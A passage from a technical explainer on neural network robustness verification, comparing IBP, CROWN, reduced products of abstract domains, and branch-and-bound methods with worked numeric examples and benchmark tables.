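| IBP | −0.6 | 0.3 | −1.2 |
| CROWN, adaptive slope | 1.4 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Interval arithmetic on the overlaps | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

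This example has only one rival, so combining the final bounds would give −0.6. The proof succeeds only because the two methods share their results halfway through the network.

Giving CROWN the overlaps would not have been enough. The range of m(y) would become 0.3 to 1.5, which makes its ReLU active, so CROWN would replace the ReLU with m(y) and continue backwards. It would then use the same poor lower line for neuron A as before and get −0.6 again, so the final bound would not reflect the fact that m(y) is at least 0.3.

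A verifier can avoid this by adding the ranges as separate constraints. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls such constraints redundant because they already follow from the exact network, but they can still tighten a relaxed one. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021) shows that without them, a computationally demanding relaxation can give looser bounds than the triangle, even on very small networks.

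Abstract interpretation, a theory first developed for analysing ordinary programs, has a general form of this exchange, called a reduced product. A verifier based on the theory encloses the possible values at each layer in a set of a fixed type, such as a box or a zonotope. Each type is called an abstract domain. If two domains run separately and are combined only at the output, the result for each rival is no better than the larger of their two bounds. In a reduced product, the domains exchange information before the output. For example, the zonotope analysis can use the box's lower bound to rule out negative values for a ReLU's output.

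*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) recommends combining abstract domains when one alone is too imprecise. PyRAT offers boxes, zonotopes with or without extra inequality constraints, and a version of DeepPoly. *Reduced Products of Abstract Domains for Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Mazzucato and Urban, 2021) also combines domains, but to prove fairness instead of robustness.

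Compared with a union of verdicts, sharing ranges takes more engineering. Anyone can form a union from published results years later, but these methods must work on the same representation of the network and exchange results while they run. They also depend on each other's correctness. A faulty verifier adds false certificates to a union only for inputs that it certifies itself. With shared ranges, one wrong range at a hidden neuron can lead to a false certificate that none of the methods would have issued alone. (Sharing can also expose a fault. If one method puts a neuron above 0.5 and another puts it below 0.3 on the same nonempty region, at least one of them is wrong.)

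The same applies to ranges that are only probably right. Marzari and colleagues estimate hidden-layer ranges from sampled inputs and feed them into linear relaxations. The radius they could certify grew by up to 3.62 times compared with ordinary verifiers, but the certificates hold only with high probability, even though the relaxation is sound.

### When a looser range gives a better bound

Most of these methods rely on tighter hidden ranges giving tighter final bounds. They usually do, but the adaptive slope can reverse this, as in the earlier example where CROWN-IBP gave a better bound than CROWN. The same happens in the one-variable network at x₀ = 0.1 and ε = 1. With neuron A's exact range, −0.9 to 1.1, CROWN's bound is −0.5. With the looser but still valid range −1.2 to 1.1, the negative part is longer, so the slope switches to 0. The bound rises to 0.3, and CROWN certifies the input.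 The jump of 0.8 occurs as the lower end of the range passes −1.1.

CROWN would not use loose ranges in the first layer, where exact ones are easy to compute. In deeper layers, both wider and narrower ranges are often available, and using the narrower ones can make CROWN fail to certify an input it would certify with the wider ones. A verifier that intersects ranges is therefore not guaranteed to certify every input that at least one of its components certifies.

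A tighter range can also lower CROWN's final bound for reasons other than the slope rule. In the network with two inputs, suppose that the ReLU after m(y) had a lower slope of 0 while its range was −0.5 to 1.5. CROWN's final bound would be 1.4 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.1. Raising the lower end of the range to 0.3 would make this ReLU active and lower the bound to −0.6. A triangle LP that also requires every neuron to stay within its range does not have this problem, because a tighter range only removes points from the set over which it minimises.

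The simplest remedy is to keep the final bound from each run and take the largest. A program can also choose the line independently of the range. At x₀ = 0.1, α-CROWN can reach a bound of 0.355 with the exact range and a slope of 0.05.

LeCates and Wu explain that even α-CROWN may loosen a hidden range if this improves the output bound. They prevent this in Luna because looser ranges can leave more neurons unstable in later layers. After each step, Luna keeps the tighter of the old and new values at each end of every range. It ignores this choice when computing the gradient, so slopes that produced a loose range can recover. On GPUs, Luna's average output ranges were narrower than auto_LiRPA's on six of eleven benchmarks, equal on four and 0.05% wider on one. The two programs differ in other ways, so this result does not isolate the effect of keeping tight ranges.

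Luna's developers also check whether CROWN's bounds are at least as tight as IBP's on every test instance. A correct implementation of plain CROWN would fail this check on the one-variable network at x₀ = 0.1.

### Splitting the problem

Two verifiers can also divide an input's ball between them. Take the one-variable network at x₀ = 1.1 with ε = 2, so that x lies between −0.9 and 3.1, and cut this interval in the middle:

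| Part of the ball | IBP's bound | CROWN's bound |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 to 3.1 (all of it) | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| −0.9 to 1.1 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| 1.1 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 1.4 |

IBP, CROWN and the triangle LP all fail on the whole ball, where the LP's bound is −0.0725. After the cut, IBP proves only the left half and CROWN only the right. Every allowed input lies in one of the halves, so the network is robust on the whole ball. The bound for each part is the larger of the two methods' bounds, and the bound for the whole ball is the smallest of the parts' bounds, which is 0.3 here.

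Branch and bound repeats this step. It computes a bound for each part, sets aside the parts with a positive bound and splits the others again, until no parts are left or it finds a counterexample. It is sound if the parts cover the ball and each bound is valid on its part, so the method may differ from part to part.

Because cutting the ball is impractical for images, verifiers for image classifiers usually split on whether a chosen neuron is on or off. In the example, neurons A and B give four cases. Xu and colleagues' basic method replaces each split neuron by 0 or by its input but still minimises over the whole ball:

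| Case | Bound on the whole ball | Inputs that belong to the case |
|---|---|---|
| A off, B off | 0.4 | x below 0 |
| A on, B on | 1.4 | x from 1 upwards |
| A on, B off | −0.5 | x from 0 to 1 |
| A off, B on | −1.7 | none |

The last two bounds are valid but too loose to help, because each reaches its minimum at a point outside its case. No neurons are left to split, so the search would end without an answer. Xu and colleagues prove that branch and bound with such bounds alone is incomplete for this reason. They pass the unresolved cases to an LP solver, which takes the conditions on x into account. Here it would raise the third bound to 0.4 and find that the fourth case is impossible. Their verifier calls the solver only when the fast bounds can make no more progress or too many cases accumulate.

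They compared this combination with BaBSR, an earlier branch-and-bound verifier that solves an LP for every case. The problems came from three CIFAR-10 networks, with an hour allowed for each. The table gives averages for the hard problems on the base network and for all problems on the other two.

| Network | BaBSR: time, cases, timeouts | Xu and colleagues: time, cases, timeouts |
|---|---|---|
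| Base, hard problems | 2,875 s; 1,843; 35.2% | 634 s; 96,755; 13.0% |
| Wide | 3,326 s; 455; 50.3% | 375 s; 53,481; 8.5% |
| Deep | 2,855 s; 365; 54.0% | 82 s; 1,439; 1.6% |

The faster verifier examined far more cases, over 50 times as many on the base network, but finished sooner because it could process hundreds at once on a GPU. The hardware accounts for a good part of its speed advantage. Another GPU verifier with the same basic rule for choosing neurons took 628 seconds on the hard base problems, about the same as Xu and colleagues' 634. On the deep network, however, it took 230 seconds.

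The current version of α,β-CROWN combines most of these techniques. According to Ladner and colleagues, it optimises hidden ranges and final bounds together, splits neurons, and includes each case's conditions directly in its bound propagation. For smaller networks, it can also pass α-CROWN's ranges to an exact solver.

Splitting on each additional neuron can multiply the work, whereas a union needs only one run per verifier. If a verifier proves 999 of 1,000 parts before the time limit, the input remains uncertified. But the finished proofs stay valid, so a second verifier needs to work only on the remaining part.
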